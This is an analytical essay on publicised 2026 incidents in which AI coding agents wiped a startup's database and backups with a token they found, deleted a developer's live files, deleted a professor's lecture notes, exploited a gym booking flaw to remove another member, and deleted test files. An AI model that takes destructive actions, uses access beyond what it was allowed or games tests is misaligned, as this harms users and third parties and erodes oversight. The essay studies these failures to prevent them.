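PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April its founder, Jer Crane, published a long first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before they reach customers. According to Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, this is what happened:

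1. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials.
2. It searched local files for another way in and found an API token, a key that lets a program give orders to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It used the token to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.
4. The volume held the live customer database and its backups. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

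*Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites this incident to show the damage that can follow when an instruction leaves the scope of a task unclear. Crane's account suggests a different problem, since he says the agent broke explicit rules against destructive actions. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, he put even more of the blame on the systems around the model. One call could erase a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the data, and the token worked across environments.

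The two views are partly compatible. If the agent thought the volume belonged only to staging, it was wrong about its target, as agents in UnderSpecBench often were. Telling it to stay in staging might not have helped, because it could have deleted the volume while believing it was complying. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the company hadn't realised that the token allowed that kind of access, so it couldn't have known to rule it out in a request.

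Crane and Railway both had commercial reasons to present the incident in their own favor. Crane stressed that Railway had been encouraging customers to use coding agents. PocketOS had been rebuilding what it could by hand before Railway reported that it had recovered the data. Railway also added a delay before deletions take effect, so that owners can cancel a mistaken one.

This case also fits best as one where the agent broke a stated limit, if Crane's rules were as clear as he reports.

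### The test copy

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a live project that analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechRadar, the developer had told the agent to copy the necessary files, make and test the repairs in the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The agent finished ten of the eleven repair jobs without trouble. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

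*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there.

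The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. Only 7,332 of the deleted files belonged to the old mirror, so about 87% of what the agent deleted was outside the folder it meant to clear. The losses included much of the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions that developers normally use to undo a mistake. Git could still list thousands of files by name but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on another machine.

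The only evidence is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* has "allegedly" in its headline. But the mechanism is believable, because following links by mistake is an old and familiar bug in clean-up scripts.

On this account, the agent broke a limit the user had stated, but it seems to have been trying to comply. It knew that it should delete only the mirror but was wrong about where the mirror ended, so a more emphatic ban on touching the originals would not have helped much. A warning that the mirror was full of junctions might have worked, if the developer had thought to give one. The agent could also have found the junctions by inspecting the folder before deleting it.

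Asking the developer to approve the script in advance might not have saved the files either. The developer would probably have said yes, since deleting the old mirror was the task, and would have needed to know how the script treated links to spot the danger.

### The lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published in November. Claude deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his entire current syllabus. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which stores copies of users' files on its own servers. He told the story publicly as a warning about using AI for mundane tasks.

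This case is hard to classify. A request to renumber pages doesn't forbid deleting them, so the user never stated that limit. But a colleague wouldn't need to be told, and Claude's developers ask it to respect unstated standards like this one. The deletion could also have been accidental. The agent might have removed the originals on purpose, thinking it had saved renumbered versions, or a faulty command might have destroyed them. Only the record of its commands could show which happened.

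### The gym class

In the August case, Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw running Claude to get a place in a popular morning gym class in Melbourne. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the rules allowed. It then removed another person from a waiting list, which Andrew had never asked it to do. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) relays the original report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster.

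Other reports differ on the details. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) describes the second act as cancelling another member's booking and attributes it to a flaw in how the system checked authorisation. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) is more cautious about the whole story, as its title suggests. Andrew's wording is also uncertain. The headline of TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* gives his request as "move me to the top of the list", which is more than a request for a booking.

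If those were his words, they help to explain what followed. Someone can reach the top of a waiting list only if the people ahead leave it or move down. An ordinary member presumably has no proper way to make that happen, so he was asking for something the agent had no permitted way to do. A human assistant would have rung the gym or reported that it couldn't be done, but the agent treated the flaw in the software as one more way to do it.

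This is the clearest of the five cases of missing information, since nobody appears to have stated a limit on how the agent could carry out the request. The implied limit should also have been the easiest to infer. Most people would know not to take a stranger's place in a class, just as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's worker knows to walk round the vase without being told.

The agent also lacked authority because Andrew had no right to give away someone else's place. He could let it use his own account, but only the gym could decide who was next. The removal would still have been unauthorised if the agent had asked "Shall I remove the person ahead of you?" and Andrew had typed "yes". Clarification questions establish what the user wants, which isn't enough when the action affects somebody else.

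### What an agent's apology is worth

In three of these cases the agent wrote about its mistake afterwards. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken its rules. Baude's agent wrote, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The agent working for the developer with the mirror began its message by telling him to stop and read, because it had broken something.

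Messages in which an agent apologizes for its actions make good headlines, and readers easily mistake them for confessions. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates an answer from the text in front of it, which usually includes its earlier commands, any rules it was given and the user's complaint. It may have little or no access to the processing that produced the command. An angry user and a list of broken rules are enough to prompt a fluent apology, whatever the cause was, and an explanation such as "carelessness" would fit almost any accident.

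A developer's experiment shows an easy way to test such explanations. Massively Parallel Procrastination's *That time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026) describes how Claude removed one check from a test file and then deleted a whole file of tests. The next day, the developer stopped it just before it ran a command to delete every file with "test" in its name. The developer then opened five sessions, asked each why this kept happening, and called one of the explanations "truly nutty".

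Conflicting answers to the same question can't all be right. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, because five copies of one model could make the same plausible guess. The question was also leading. It included the claim that the deletions had been getting worse, which prompted the sessions to explain a trend they may have had no record of.

The Verge recommended taking details of the PocketOS story "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot. The factual parts of an agent's explanation are still useful where someone can check them. Railway's records could confirm which call deleted the volume, and a session log could show whether the agent had looked anything up first. Neither could confirm that the agent "guessed" in the way a person does.

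What an agent writes while working is usually better evidence than what it writes after somebody complains. The comment about looping until everything old was gone came from a command that OpenClaw was running, before anyone had asked for its reasons. The mirror script's log is even better evidence, because a program counted the files as it deleted them. The message to the developer was useful because it raised the alarm promptly and honestly, but it arrived after the script had finished.

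### What would have prevented the damage

Each entry below is a judgment about what would probably have happened if one thing had been different.

| Incident | Better-worded request | Backup the agent couldn't delete | Narrower access | Working stop command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | No, Yue had told it to wait | Would have restored the email | Would have prevented it | Would have saved some email |
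| PocketOS | Probably not | Would have restored most of the data | Would have prevented it | Too slow |
| Test copy | Probably not | Would have restored most of the files | Would have prevented it | Would have saved some files, if used at once |
| Lecture notes | Perhaps | Did restore the files | Would have protected the originals | Unclear |
| Gym class | Probably | No use | Needed a fix at the gym | Unclear |

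A better-worded request would probably have prevented one of the five incidents, and perhaps two. Andrew could have added "use only the normal booking page, and don't affect anyone else's place". A TechRadar writer who covered the gym incident resolved to add a safeguard to every prompt, which is a reasonable habit. Baude could have asked for the renumbering in a separate copy, although it is hard to foresee that renumbering might delete notes. In the other three incidents, Yue, the developer and, by his own account, Crane had already stated the limit that mattered.

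Backups that the agent's command couldn't reach would have reversed all four deletions. PocketOS had backups, but one call erased them along with the data. The developer had a version history, but it was inside the project folder. Baude's files survived because Dropbox had kept copies that the deletion didn't destroy. A service that syncs folders may copy a deletion to every device, so recovery depends on how long the service keeps old versions, which is worth checking. A backup also restores only what somebody saved before the accident.

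A backup would not have helped the gym member who lost a place, which is a reason to be stricter about actions that affect other people than about changes to the user's own files.

Narrower access could have prevented four of the incidents outright and the fifth with the gym's help. If OpenClaw had been able to read Yue's email but not delete any without a click from her, losing the instruction would have done no harm. If the only token the agent at PocketOS could reach had worked only on staging, the agent would have got stuck on its login problem and had to report it. That is inconvenient, but users should want an agent to do this when it has run out of permitted options.

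The test copy shows that such limits have to be built carefully. A rule that lets the agent delete anything whose path begins with the mirror's name would have allowed all the damage, because the path to a linked file begins that way too. The software has to check where each file is actually stored. Claude Code includes a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can access, but Antipov points out that on Windows it works only with WSL2, an additional Linux layer.

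In the gym case, the missing limit was in the booking system, which should have checked that whoever cancels a booking has the right to cancel it. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, notes that many small businesses have similar gaps. Few members would have spent an evening looking for the flaw to get into a class, but an agent can find one while carrying out a routine task.

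Yue's is the only case in which a stop command would clearly have mattered, because at least three minutes passed between her first message and her last. A dependable stop command has to work without the model's cooperation. The model has to interpret "stop" typed into the chat like any other text, whereas a button in the harness can end the program or withdraw its access to the account. The user also has to be able to reach the control, and Yue couldn't stop the agent remotely. CoClaw notes that stopping an agent and approving its actions are separate problems. Yue needed a way to do both, but her approval rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation.

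In the faster cases, a person would have had almost no time to intervene. The mirror script deleted about 470 live files a second on average, so a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost around 4,700. At PocketOS, a single command did all the damage, so nobody could have interrupted it partway through.

### Why publicised incidents can't give a rate

Like the complaints on Reddit, publicised incidents show neither how many tasks people delegated nor how many failed. Suppose agents carried out a billion tasks in 2026 and five disasters made the news. If those were the only disasters, the rate would be one in 200 million, but if only one disaster in 10,000 made the news, it would be one in 20,000.

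Reporters also choose incidents that make good stories. They are more likely to cover an alignment director who can't stop her own agent, or a law professor who loses his syllabus, than an accountant who restores a deleted spreadsheet from a backup. The Reddit post about the mirror drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and InternetUA attributes much of the fun to the agent's blunt message. The same loss might have reached far fewer people if the message had been duller.

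Claude was the model in at least four of the five incidents. The count also depends on how many people use Claude and what they use it for, so it doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous than its rivals. For example, a model has more chances to delete a live database if people often give it access to them.

One incident can also produce many reports. The ABC's story about the hacked gym led to coverage on technology sites and an American radio station's website within two weeks. Anyone counting articles would count this incident several times, especially since the reports disagree about whether the agent cancelled a booking or removed someone from a waiting list.

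Some reports get the cause wrong. One discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, was about a claim that Claude Code kept resetting a project to the version on the server, which can discard unsaved work. A commenter called Jarred investigated and found that Claude Code contained no code to do this by itself. The most likely explanation was that the developer had set up a task that repeated every ten minutes. Another commenter guessed that the developer had asked for something innocent, such as syncing with the server periodically. If so, the fault lay in an underspecified request, which the agent carried out faithfully.
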